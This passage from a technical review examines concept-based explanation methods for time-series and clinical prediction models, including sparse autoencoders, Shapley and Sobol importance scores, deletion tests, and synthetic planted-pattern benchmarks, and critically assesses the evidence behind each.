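The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't shrink feature strengths the way an L1 penalty would. This helps engineers read a feature's strength as the steepness of a slope.

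Finally, a continuity penalty discourages the features from flickering between neighbouring patches. It adds up the changes in all the feature strengths and multiplies the sum by a weight that depends on how similar the raw patches are:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two patches after scaling and $\sigma$ is 1 in the main experiments. At a distance of 0.5 the weight is 0.88, so a change of features is expensive. At a distance of 2 it is 0.14, and the features are fairly free to change when a spike arrives.

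After this training, a short second stage also trains TSAE to preserve the frozen model's forecasts. The added loss term is the squared difference between forecasts from the reconstructed and original activations, divided by the variance of the original forecasts.

### How well TSAE rebuilds PatchTST

Liu and Xie compared TSAE with four other sparse autoencoders on three ETT datasets and a weather dataset, training each three times. TSAE had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest forecast error on all four datasets. Forecast error here is how much PatchTST's forecasts change when the reconstruction is swapped in, as a fraction of the forecasts' variance. For TSAE on ETTh1, the results table lists it as 5.10 in thousandths, or about half a percent, which is far less damage than the Chronos autoencoder appears to do.

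TSAE's lead over the other autoencoders is less impressive. On ETTh1, the runner-up was an ordinary L1 autoencoder with 0.0053, and the gap was smaller than the standard deviation across the three runs. On ETTh2, the gap was a substantial 26%. But only TSAE went through the second training stage, which directly reduces the quantity being compared, and no experiment tests TSAE without that stage. Its dictionary is also bigger, with 3,584 features against 2,048 for the competitors. It has 1,792 shared features and 256 private ones for each of ETT's seven variables, so each token can use only 2,048 of them.

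The best autoencoder depends on the forecaster's architecture as well. TSAE also did best on iTransformer, a transformer that treats each whole variable as a token. On DLinear, a much simpler linear forecaster, an autoencoder with gates but no private dictionaries had a lower forecast error than TSAE (0.0069 compared with 0.0079).

Many features are active at once, which is a bigger concern for anyone who wants to interpret them. Liu and Xie's settings keep 192 to 320 features active per token, or 9% to 16% of the 2,048 available, and TSAE's averages were between 205 and 251. Explaining one short patch of one variable would therefore mean looking at more than 200 features. By comparison, the Chronos autoencoders used 64 out of 8,192. Liu and Xie don't give the width of PatchTST's hidden layer, but if it is below about 200, the sparse description contains more non-zero numbers than the activation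 it describes, and a low reconstruction error is not much of an achievement.

The paper's examples keep each token's 24 strongest features, a manageable number that also allows a fair test of continuity. On ETTh1, about ten of these carried over from one patch to the next with TSAE, and seven or eight with the L1 autoencoder. On ETTh2, the figures were about 19 and 15. However, the continuity penalty may explain little of this advantage. Removing it raised the rate at which features changed on ETTh1 only from 0.086 to 0.091, whereas removing the private dictionaries raised it to 0.145. Part of that larger increase may be an artefact, since the rate also depends on dictionary size.

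Better reconstruction did not make features more meaningful. Liu and Xie correlated feature strengths with measurable properties of the raw patches, such as slope and volatility. On ETTh2, the average correlation was 0.57 for TSAE and 0.75 for an autoencoder with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. On ETTh1, TSAE scored 0.54 and the L1 version 0.65. They say that reconstruction and meaning have to be checked separately.

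Their ablations are small but well designed. They selected features that tracked a physical property and paired each with a control feature that was active about equally often but tracked the property less closely. Then they removed each feature from the reconstruction and measured how much the forecast changed. Removing the selected shared features changed it 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing the controls, on all three ETT datasets. For private features, the ratio was 3.0 on ETTh1 but only 1.1 and 1.3 on the other two. Each feature was tested on just 12 samples, all chosen because the feature was strongly active in them. The comparison is still more informative than 392 positive numbers, because the reconstruction error is the same for the selected features and the controls.

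### Clinical concepts with a time and a few variables

A clinical episode in hospital records can last many hours and involve several measurements, but a standard sparse autoencoder tends to find features tied to single tokens. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents TI-SAE, a method that builds the time span and the choice of variables into the dictionary.

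The data come from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public databases of intensive-care records. Each record covers 48 hours and up to 135 variables, including laboratory values, vital signs and drugs. The networks predict whether a patient will die in hospital, return within 30 days or stay longer than a week. TI-SAE takes a frozen network's activations for all the recorded events and arranges them in a grid with one row per hour and one column per variable. Most cells are empty because hospitals don't measure every variable every hour.

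TI-SAE has 1,280 dictionary entries, each with up to four time windows. A window is a bell curve over the hours,

$$g(t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$. If the centre is hour 20 and the width is 3 hours, the window has a value of 0.61 at hour 23 and 0.01 at hour 29. The method calculates the centres and widths afresh for every patient from the entry's activation over time, so the same concept can appear early in one stay and late in another.

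The reconstruction of the cell for hour $t$ and variable $v$ is

$$\hat h_{t,v} = b + \sum_k a_k(t)\, m_k(t)\, w_{k,v}\, p_k,$$

where $a_k(t)$ is the strength of concept $k$, $m_k(t)$ is the sum of its selected windows (capped at 1), $w_{k,v}$ is its weight on the variable and $p_k$ is its direction in the activations. At most three variables have a weight above zero. A concept built on creatinine, urea and urine output therefore can't be used to reconstruct a blood-pressure reading. A further penalty pushes each concept towards variables from one organ system.

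All of this describes what the network represents. To find out what drives a prediction, Yeo and colleagues train a second, small network called the selector. It weights each patient's windows so that the chosen ones alone reproduce the frozen network's output and leaving them out weakens the prediction.

For one patient who died, the concepts formed a readable sequence: declining kidney function around hour 20, acute kidney injury with little urine around hour 33, and coma around hour 46. Other concepts are harder to interpret. One for severe metabolic acidosis includes a type of insulin, perhaps because diabetic patients are often acidotic. A concept for stable circulation gives weight to a heart-failure marker that nobody had measured in any of the example patients.

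### Where TI-SAE's lead comes from

Yeo and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the events that an explanation ranked as most important, in steps up to half of all events, and averaging the change in the prediction. They replaced each removed value with the same patient's nearest value of the same variable to keep the record realistic. They applied this test to five networks: a transformer that sorts values into bins, the same transformer with pretraining, and three published designs (HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS).

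They also built a baseline, Cluster-TCAV, from the older methods in this field. Like ACE, it groups activations with k-means, here into 50 clusters of hospital events. It uses each cluster's centre as the concept activation vector and averages the directional derivatives over the training data. Clusters that do no better than 20 random directions get an importance of zero. Each event in a new record then receives the importance of its nearest cluster.

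The table shows the average change in the prediction. Higher values mean the events in the explanation matter more. Temporal saliency rescaling, a gradient method, was the strongest attribution method throughout.

| Network | TI-SAE | TI-SAE, windows chosen by activation only | Cluster-TCAV | Best attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned transformer | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.063 |
| Same, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.054 |
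| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.071 |

TI-SAE's faithfulness ranking depends on how events are removed. It came first on four of the five networks with the replacement Yeo and colleagues prefer, on two when they deleted events outright, and on one when they replaced values with the variable's median. Their preferred method is probably the most realistic of the three, so giving it priority is defensible, but the claim of the highest faithfulness holds only when events are removed that way.

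The table also shows that most of TI-SAE's result comes from the selector. When activation strength alone decides which windows count, TI-SAE does worse than Cluster-TCAV on every network. Cluster-TCAV had no selector, and it assigns an event the same importance in every patient. Nobody has tested Cluster-TCAV with a trained selector, so the comparison doesn't establish that a sparse autoencoder finds better concepts than k-means. The selector also learns to do something very close to what the test measures, an advantage that gradient methods don't have.

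The component ablations point the same way. Yeo and colleagues ran them on the binned transformer, predicting death in MIMIC-III, where the complete method scores 0.149:

- Without the time windows, the score was 0.145, so the windows hardly affect faithfulness. They do affect readability, because without them the concepts were active almost evenly across all 48 hours.
- Without the penalty for mixing organ systems, the score rose to 0.184. The share of concepts with at least two variables from the same system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%.
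- Without the limit on variables per concept, the score fell to 0.061. Each concept then involved 22 to 37 variables.
- A standard sparse autoencoder with a modified selector scored 0.155, slightly more than TI-SAE. The selector needed extra information about which variables each feature responded to, since the autoencoder itself does not record this.
- A selector trained directly on the network's activations, with no dictionary, scored only 0.038.

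A dictionary is therefore necessary, but it doesn't have to be this one. Yeo and colleagues accept this and present the windows as a way to make concepts readable. The result for organ systems is more awkward. Concepts look medically tidy partly because training rewards tidiness, and the explanation became more faithful without that reward. The network may well combine kidney and liver values in ways not found in textbooks, and a dictionary that discourages such combinations will tend to hide them.

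A similar trade-off influenced the choice of layer. For the pretrained transformer, the earliest layer tested scored 0.216 on this task, more than twice the 0.091 of the layer the researchers used. They rejected the earliest layer because its explanations agreed poorly with an established score for organ failure. Clinicians would probably prefer the chosen layer too, but agreement with medical knowledge is only evidence that an explanation is plausible. If a network relies on something medically odd, an accurate explanation of it should look odd.

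TI-SAE clearly failed on STraTS, where it scored 0.016 while simple gradient methods reached about 0.07. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. After each step, STraTS averages the new activations with the old ones instead of normalising them, which they argue makes all the activations increasingly alike. The cell for creatinine at hour 20 would then contain little that is specific to creatinine or to that hour, so organising the dictionary by variable and hour would be of little help. Scores were low at every layer, which fits this explanation, but Yeo and colleagues did not retrain STraTS without the averaging to confirm it.

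They also removed concepts directly from the reconstruction, in order of importance. After 26 removals, the predicted probability had moved by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 when concepts were removed in random order. As in the Chronos study, these shifts are measured from the original network's output, so they include reconstruction error. But the random removals include the same error, so the difference of 0.071 is a fair estimate of what the ranking adds. The plot of the results also marks the shift caused by reconstruction alone, which would have been very useful in the Chronos study.

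The dictionary carried over reasonably well to newer patients. Applied without retraining to MIMIC-IV records from 2014 onwards, the method scored 0.130 instead of 0.149. However, 440 of the 1,280 concepts were never selected there, up from 26, and both databases come from the same hospital. (The later section on stability covers repeat runs, and clinicians' ratings of the labels come in the section on naming.)

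### Explaining a model from the outside

The autoencoder in Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, never receives the network's activations. Its input is the raw series. The encoder turns the series into a sparse list of concepts, the decoder turns the list back into a series, and the network then makes a prediction from the rebuilt series. Training minimises

$$\|x-\tilde x\|^2 + \eta\,\|c\|_0 + \|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{cc}} + \lambda L_{\text{cf}},$$

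where $x$ is the series, $\tilde x$ its reconstruction, $c$ the list of concepts, $\|c\|_0$ the number that are active and $f$ the network. The third term makes the network's prediction survive the reconstruction. $L_{\text{cc}}$ recombines concepts from different series, decodes the mixture and checks that the encoder recovers it. $L_{\text{cf}}$ trains the autoencoder so that the same change to a concept has a similar effect on the prediction in different series.

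This approach works even on networks that outsiders cannot inspect. Oublal and colleagues include TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster they could reach only through an online service. The other methods in this section would not work on it.

TimeSAE's concepts support a weaker claim about the network than the features of an autoencoder trained on activations, which are candidates for what the network represents. Each entry in TimeSAE's dictionary is a pattern in the data, and the network need not represent it as a unit, even if removing it changes the prediction. Suppose a heartbeat network responds only to the width of the main spike. TimeSAE might learn "tall, wide spike" as one concept because tall spikes in the recordings are usually wide. Removing that concept would change the prediction, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that height matters to the network.

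Oublal and colleagues prove that TimeSAE correctly ranks two concepts by how much changing each one affects the prediction, provided that its approximation error is small enough. When the concepts have similar effects, the error has to be very small. An analyst cannot determine from the proof whether a particular trained autoencoder meets this condition.

Their faithfulness score has the same weakness as the Chronos ablations. They remove the relevant concepts, decode the rest to get a series $\tilde x^-$, and calculate

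$$F = \|f(x)-f(\tilde x^-)\|^2.$$

A higher $F$ counts as better. Since $f(x)$ is the prediction for the original series, $F$ includes any change in the prediction caused by reconstruction error, so an autoencoder that returned pure noise could score very well. Replacing $f(x)$ with $f(\tilde x)$ would fix this. On the published score, TimeSAE ranked first on three of five datasets and second on the other two. It scored 2.12 on ETTh1, compared with 1.90 for the best competing method.

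One experiment in the paper suggests that reconstruction error is not the main source of these scores, but the table reporting it is not very reliable. Removing the term that preserves the prediction should have distorted the predictions more and raised $F$, but $F$ fell from 2.12 to 1.31. The table is supposed to report results on FreqShapes, a synthetic dataset, yet its scores for the complete method, 0.741 for locating the important time steps and 2.12 for $F$, are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for ETTh1.

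## Measuring how much a prediction depends on a concept

Removing a concept, as in the ablations on forecasting and clinical models, is one way to measure its importance, but other measures can rank the same concepts differently. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, found four concepts in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One consisted of direct attacks ("worst", "awful") and another of milder negative wording ("not", "doesn't"). Adding phrases with direct attacks to the end of test reviews lowered the network's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding milder phrases lowered it only to 0.364. But the milder wording scored higher, 0.306 against 0.280, on a measure of how much each concept contributes to correct predictions. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder wording helps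 the network recognise weakly negative reviews. Both rankings can be right, because a concept can change predictions a lot and still be needed for few of them.

### Gradient scores

Gradient scores require the least computation. The TCAV score uses only the sign of each derivative, whereas ECLAD-ts and CENDRe also use its size and give each channel its own score.

ECLAD-ts first reduces the class scores $y$ to one number,

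$$g(y)=\|y\mathbf{1}^T-\mathbf{1}y^T\|,$$

which combines the differences between all pairs of classes. With two classes it is proportional to the gap between their scores, so a large value means a confident network. The relevance of concept $j$ in channel $p$ of recording $x$ is

$$r_{j,p}(x)=\sum_t m_j(x,t)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_{t,p}},$$

where $m_j$ is the concept's mask of zeros and ones. Holzapfel and colleagues average this over the recordings that contain the concept. They then divide by the largest absolute average, which puts every score between −1 and 1.

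The image version of the method adds up absolute values, but ECLAD-ts keeps the sign because a positive gradient moves the class scores apart and a negative one brings them together. Holzapfel and colleagues therefore take a score near −1 to mean that the concept makes the network less sure of its prediction. With absolute values, such a concept would look the same as one that strongly supports the prediction.

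The sign of the sum can be misleading. The sum is the rate at which the gap grows when every measurement in the stretch rises by the same amount, and raising an inverted wave makes it shallower. If the network relies on that wave, raising it shrinks the gap, so the concept gets a negative score even though it made the network more confident. Gradients can also cancel out. If the network responds to the steepness of a slope, the gradient might be +1 at the top and −1 at the foot, giving a signed sum of 0 but a sum of absolute values of 2. An analyst should compute both sums before dismissing a concept.

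CENDRe weights the gradients by how much each measurement contributes to the concept. Its relevance is the overlap between the concept mask and the class's sensitivity to the input:

$$r_{c,k}(x)=\sum_t m_k(x,t)\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_t}.$$

Suppose the mask has values 0.5, 1 and 0 at three time steps, and the class gradients there are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.9. The overlap is 0.4, while a plain sum of the gradients would be −0.4. The large negative gradient does not affect the overlap because its mask value is 0, meaning that raising that measurement does not make the concept clearer. For frequency masks, CENDRe uses the class's sensitivity to the power at each frequency.

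*CENDRe* treats the sign of a single score as meaningless and looks for opposite signs across classes, because a concept that raises every class score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. For each concept and channel, it takes half the difference between the score of the most affected class and the average score of the others. Scores of 0.8 and −0.6 for two classes give 0.7, while 0.8 and 0.8 give 0.

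Both methods divide by the largest value they find, so some concept always scores 1 or −1, even if the network hardly uses any of them. They also average only over recordings where the concept occurs. A rare concept can therefore outrank one that affects most predictions.

### When the gradient is zero

A gradient can miss a concept when the output is saturated, meaning that there is already more evidence than the network needs. Suppose a class score depends on a concept's strength $a$ as

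$$s(a)=1-\max(0,\,1-a).$$

The score rises until $a=1$ and then stays at 1. In a recording with $a=3$, the gradient is zero, even though removing the concept would lower the score from 1 to 0. The gradient is most likely to miss a concept's effect in the clearest examples of the pattern. CENDRe avoids one source of this problem by using class scores instead of probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1, but earlier layers can flatten out too.

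Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient while all the concepts grow from zero to their actual amounts:

$$\varphi_i=u_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial h(\alpha uV)}{\partial u_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $u_i$ is the amount of concept $i$, $V$ is the dictionary and $h$ is the rest of the network. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that. The average is 1/3, and multiplying by the amount, 3, gives 1, the same as the effect of removal.

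The choice is easier at the last hidden layer, where Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that four scores, including integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the concept's amount, rank concepts optimally for removal tests. As in MCD, each concept contributes separately to the class score. Its contribution is $u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$, where $u_i$ is the concept's amount, $v_i$ is its direction and $w$ is the list of class weights. The plain gradient is only $v_i\cdot w$, which is the same whether or not the concept is present. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) works out more generally when concept contributions add up to the prediction, and bounds the gap when they don't.

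Measuring concepts' contributions to single predictions also shows differences that are lost in a class average. Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that peel texture was the most important concept for 90% of the pictures that a network classified as lemons. When the most important concept was instead a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

### Completeness and Shapley values

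A high score for each of ten concepts doesn't guarantee that the ten together explain the predictions. Yeh and colleagues measure this with completeness. For a set of concepts $S$,

$$\eta(S)=\frac{A(S)-A_0}{A_{\text{full}}-A_0},$$

where $A_{\text{full}}$ is the network's normal accuracy, $A_0$ is the accuracy of guessing and $A(S)$ is the best accuracy possible from the concepts alone. To find $A(S)$, they measure how strong each concept is at every position and train a small network to turn these strengths back into activations. The rest of the original network then makes its predictions from those. If accuracy is 0.9 normally, 0.85 with the concepts and 0.5 for guessing, completeness is 0.35/0.4, or about 0.88.

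One example of why sets of concepts matter is a network whose output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can still only guess the output, so completeness is 0 until the last concept is added.

High completeness shows that the concepts contain enough information to predict the class, but the network may use different information. Suppose the heartbeat network relies only on the wide spike, and an inverted wave nearly always follows it. The small trained network could learn to rebuild the spike's activations from the wave, so the wave would appear sufficient. *CausalConceptTS* (2024) makes this objection to all measures based on association and instead uses a generative model to estimate causal effects. Training the small network can also be slow, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*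 (2024) points out.

ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues' importance score, divides the completeness of the whole set among its $m$ concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain:

$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\})-\eta(S)\big].$$

This is the same as adding the concepts in every possible order and averaging how much completeness rises when concept $i$ joins. The shares add up to the completeness of the whole set, and interchangeable concepts get equal shares.

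The table shows the rule applied to accuracy for two concepts, A and B. In one network, either concept alone is enough for perfect predictions, while in the other both are needed.

| | Either is enough | Only both together work |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy with A alone or B alone | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy with both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss from removing one | 0 | 0.5 |
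| Shapley value of each | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When either concept is enough, removing one costs nothing, so a removal test suggests that neither matters. With Shapley values, A gains 0.5 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, for an average of 0.25. The two values add up to 0.5, the total improvement over guessing. (On the completeness scale, which runs from 0 to 1, each concept would get 0.5.)

But the Shapley values are also 0.25 when both concepts are necessary, so they can't distinguish redundant concepts from concepts that are needed together. The loss from removing one concept can, so both numbers are worth reporting. Redundancy also makes it risky to discard several concepts at once, because each looks useless when only that concept is removed. *ReCAP* (2026), which prunes concepts from explanations, removes one at a time and checks each candidate against those that remain.

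Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Ten concepts form 1,024 sets, and measuring the completeness of each may require training another network, so most implementations use only a sample of the sets. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) warns that such approximations can slightly break the properties that make Shapley values attractive. This may have happened with the film reviews, where the four published scores add up to 0.90 but the concepts' completeness was 0.97. Four concepts form only 16 sets, so an exact calculation would have been feasible.

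The same rule works for concepts that an analyst defines. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) splits signals into components such as trend and calculates a Shapley value for each. It measures how much a signal's offset and scale matter in classifying human movement, and how much its trend matters in predicting machine maintenance.

### Why ConceptSHAP failed on simple recordings

Holzapfel and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP on synthetic recordings in which only one of two classes had a planted pattern. The networks were 100% accurate, but for several seeds and numbers of concepts, ConceptSHAP never reached coherent scores, whatever settings they tried. They attribute this partly to its evaluation scheme, which they say removes one concept at a time, retrains the small network and measures the loss of accuracy. If the concepts are redundant, removing any one of them does not reduce accuracy, so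 every measured loss is zero.

This describes the removal test in the table, which has the problem that Shapley values were designed to avoid. Yeh and colleagues defined ConceptSHAP as an average over all sets of concepts, including the empty set, and estimated it by regression over many sets. If Holzapfel and colleagues' code worked as they describe, it did not calculate ConceptSHAP by that definition.

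They also report estimating the Shapley values from 20 rounds of random sampling. Suppose each round adds ten concepts in a random order, and any one of them is sufficient. The first concept added gets all the credit for that round. Each concept's true score is 0.1 on the completeness scale, but it has a $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, chance of never coming first in 20 rounds. On average, more than one of the ten equally useful concepts would score zero, and with another random seed the zeros would probably fall on different concepts. Sampling alone could therefore make the scores look incoherent.

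The weight of one term in ConceptSHAP's training objective may also have affected the concepts themselves. This term rewards each concept for having examples that closely match it. Yeh and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1 on synthetic images and text, and 10 on photographs. Holzapfel and colleagues set what appears to be the same weight to 0.0001 because training did not converge otherwise. With a weight that small, training barely favours coherent concepts, which could explain why many of ConceptSHAP's masks covered broad areas.

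The poor results therefore seem to come mostly from the implementation, though exact Shapley values would probably have been disappointing too. An uninterrupted background reveals the class just as well as the planted pattern does, so both would get credit, whichever one the network uses. Tasks that require several patterns would be a fairer test.

### Sobol indices

CRAFT measures how much a concept makes the output vary. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. After many repetitions, the total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

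$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ can change. If $Y=2M_1+M_2$, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2, because variance grows with the square of the weight.

Bhusal and colleagues, who also use these indices, explain that CRAFT calculates them with the Jansen estimator. The estimator changes one concept's random number, keeps the others fixed and squares the resulting change in the output. The index's numerator is half the average of these squares.

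The index detects the influence of redundant concepts, which removing one concept misses. If the output follows the stronger of two concepts, each has an index of 0.6. Each index is also 0.6 if the output follows the weaker one, so that both must be present. Like Shapley values, the index therefore can't distinguish these two cases. The two indices add up to 1.2 because each includes the effect of the interaction between the concepts.

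Fel, Picard and colleagues removed concepts from the activations of more than 100,000 images in order of importance. The class score fell faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. They prefer the index partly because TCAV relies on gradients, which are noisy, especially far from the output. However, the test favours the index because both involve large reductions in a concept, while TCAV measures the effect of only tiny changes.

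A Sobol index has no sign, so evidence against a class can score as high as evidence for it. It is also a share of the variance, so it can be large even when the output hardly varies. Because the random numbers are independent, the network also receives unusual combinations, such as a strong spike with almost none of the wave that normally follows it.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve records the output as the analyst removes concepts, starting with the most important. Suppose the probability of the correct class falls from 1.0 to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 as the analyst removes three concepts one at a time. The area under the curve is 0.38 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. A smaller area means a better ranking. An insertion curve starts with no concepts and adds the most important first, so a larger area is better.

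Fel, Boutin and colleagues also test the sizes of the scores by removing random groups of concepts and checking whether the output changes most when the removed concepts have high scores.

The degradation score compares two deletion curves, one from removing the most important parts first and one from removing the least important first. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses it for single time steps. In the example, removing the most important concept first gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If removing the least important first gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the average difference between the curves is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.33. Both orders use the same method to replace removed parts, so subtracting one curve from the other cancels some of the damage from the replacement.

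Insertion is harder to do realistically because it starts from an almost entirely artificial signal, so Vielhaben and colleagues left it out of their image experiments. *TimeREISE* (2022) starts from a recording made up of mean values and inserts single points, which presumably look like isolated spikes at first. It found that noisy, spiky gradient maps suit insertion better than deletion.

### What to put in the gap

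Deleting part of a signal requires replacing it with other values, and the network may treat the replacement as an event. Suppose a short spike in an ECG measures 1.10, 1.60 and 0.90 millivolts, with 0.32 just before it and 0.36 just after, and the recording's median is 0.10.

| Method | Result, including the neighbours | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero fill | 0.32, 0, 0, 0, 0.36 | Two sharp steps |
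| Removal | 0.32, 0.36 | Everything after the spike moves earlier |
| Median fill | 0.32, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.36 | Two smaller steps |
| Nearest-value fill | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.36, 0.36 | A short flat stretch |

Removal leaves no artificial values, but it changes the timing. Removing a whole beat from a longer ECG would close the pause around it, which could make the next beat look premature. Removal suits hospital records better because many measurements are already missing, although a network may have learned that doctors order certain tests only for very sick patients.

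Median fill removes a sustained abnormality, such as two days of high creatinine, but can create a sudden recovery at one end and a relapse at the other. Nearest-value fill avoids these jumps but may leave the abnormality in place, because the neighbouring values are also high. *TimeSeriesScientist* (2025) uses nearest-value fill to clean data, for short gaps in signals that stay near one level. In a bearing's vibration signal, any constant value looks as if the machine had stopped, so it makes more sense to remove a frequency band. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) sets selected frequencies to zero for part of the recording and converts the result back into a signal.

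The choice of replacement can change which explanation method seems best, so a result that holds for only one kind is weak evidence. TI-SAE, for example, led on most networks only with nearest-value fill.

*timeXplain* (2020) offers further replacements, including noise and the matching stretch of another recording. It warns that explanations may be distorted if the network was not trained on data with such gaps. Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023), in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, train a generative model to produce realistic replacements. Their method needed fewer parts of the signal to explain a prediction than existing methods did. The risk is that a good generative model could reconstruct a removed spike from the surrounding signal.

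A replacement may also resemble one of the classes. If the heartbeat network classifies a flat stretch as normal, replacing any part of a normal recording with one will hardly change the prediction, even if the ranking is good. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) examines such differences between classes. An average over all classes can hide them, so plotting a separate curve for each class is safer.

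Removing concepts from the activations avoids gaps in the signal, but setting a concept to zero only makes sense if zero is a realistic value for it. In ConceptTime, each segment's concept values are shares that add up to 1, so setting them all to zero creates an impossible input. Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore repeated their deletion test twice, first replacing the zeros with equal shares for every concept, then with the average shares at that position in the training data. When the activations come from a reconstruction, the comparison must start from the full reconstruction, for the reason explained with the Chronos ablations.

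### Choosing a score

| Question | Suitable score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Would a small change in the concept affect the prediction? | Gradient score | Close to zero when the output is saturated |
| How much did the concept contribute to this prediction? | Integrated gradients, or contributions at the last layer | Depends on what counts as "no concept" |
| Do the concepts together contain enough information? | Completeness | The network may use other, correlated information |
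| How much credit does each overlapping concept deserve? | Shapley value | Same value for duplicates and partners, and noisy with few samples |
| Which concepts make the output vary most, alone or combined? | Total Sobol index | Does not show the direction of the effect |
| Does the network still need the concept when the others are present? | Removal | Misses redundant concepts, and the replacement may act as an event |

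The exact contributions are a good place to start for the heartbeat network with ten concepts at the last layer. The analyst can then remove the concepts one at a time and in all 45 pairs. If removing a pair causes much more damage than removing its two concepts separately, the two are probably redundant with each other, and the analyst should not discard either one just because its individual score is low.

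## Checking concepts against planted patterns and null models

An importance score is useful only if the concept's mask marks what the network responds to. Nobody knows the true concepts in a real network, so researchers build artificial recordings with known patterns and check whether a discovery method finds them. They can also run the method on a null model, a version of the analysis with nothing to find, and check how convincing the results still look.

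### Planting a pattern and looking for it

To test ECLAD-ts, Holzapfel and colleagues designed short patterns and planted them in artificial recordings so that the patterns determined each recording's class. They then trained networks on the recordings, ran concept discovery and compared the resulting masks with the patterns' known positions.

Let $d_k$ be the distance between the mask of concept $k$ and the nearest planted pattern, and $I_k$ the concept's importance score. A concept counts as aligned if its distance is below 20% of the largest possible distance. Representation correctness (RC) and importance correctness (IC) are

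$$\mathrm{RC}=-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{aligned}} d_k,\qquad \mathrm{IC}=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{aligned}} I_k-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{unaligned}} I_k}{\max_k I_k}.$$

A perfect RC is 0, and a method with no aligned concepts gets −0.2. IC is high when the aligned concepts have higher importance scores than the other concepts.

Suppose three concepts, the first two of them aligned, have distances of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.30 and importance scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.2. RC is then −0.06 and IC is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If the second mask became less accurate and its distance rose above the limit, RC would improve to −0.04, because only the first mask would count. RC also doesn't penalise a method for missing a planted pattern.

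The tests used InceptionTime, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, each trained with ten random seeds on three datasets:

- One class has a planted shape, and the other has only the background, a square wave with noise.
- One class has an upward bump and the other a downward bump, both on a noisy sine wave.
- Recordings with two channels have one pattern in the first channel, another in the second, or neither. These are the three classes.

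Every network reached 100% validation accuracy. ECLAD-ts had the highest average IC on all three datasets. On the first two, it had about the same RC as ECLAD, the image method it adapts, and a better RC than ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION. On the bumps, ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION never produced an aligned concept.

ECLAD-ts was the only method with aligned concepts on the two-channel recordings, but its advantage in RC there comes largely from its design. It makes one copy of each mask per channel, so if a mask marks the right time, one copy is in the right channel. The other copy doesn't count towards RC because it isn't aligned. ECLAD has a single mask for both channels, which can't match a pattern in only one. IC is a fairer test here because the copy in the right channel also has to get the higher importance score.

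### Networks that relied on the background

On the first dataset, the most important concept was usually the uninterrupted background instead of the planted shape. ECLAD-ts also found the shape but scored it lower. Holzapfel and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned a shortcut, mainly detecting whether anything interrupted the background.

This is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular because it comes from the importance scores that the experiment was meant to validate. Looking for the planted shape and looking for an unbroken background give the same predictions on these recordings. A recording with an unfamiliar bump would distinguish the two strategies, because a network that looks for the planted shape should assign it to the class without the shape, while one that looks for an unbroken background should assign it to the class with the shape.

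Holzapfel and colleagues had expected this shortcut and counted the uninterrupted background as a second planted pattern. This is a fair way to score methods that correctly identify the shortcut, but it also gives high scores to very broad masks. ConceptSHAP did well on InceptionTime because its masks often covered whole recordings of one class, which matched the uninterrupted background perfectly.

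The InceptionTime network examined on the second dataset seemed to rely mainly on whether the downward bump was present. It didn't need the upward bump, because a network only has to recognise patterns for all but one class, which means one of the two here.

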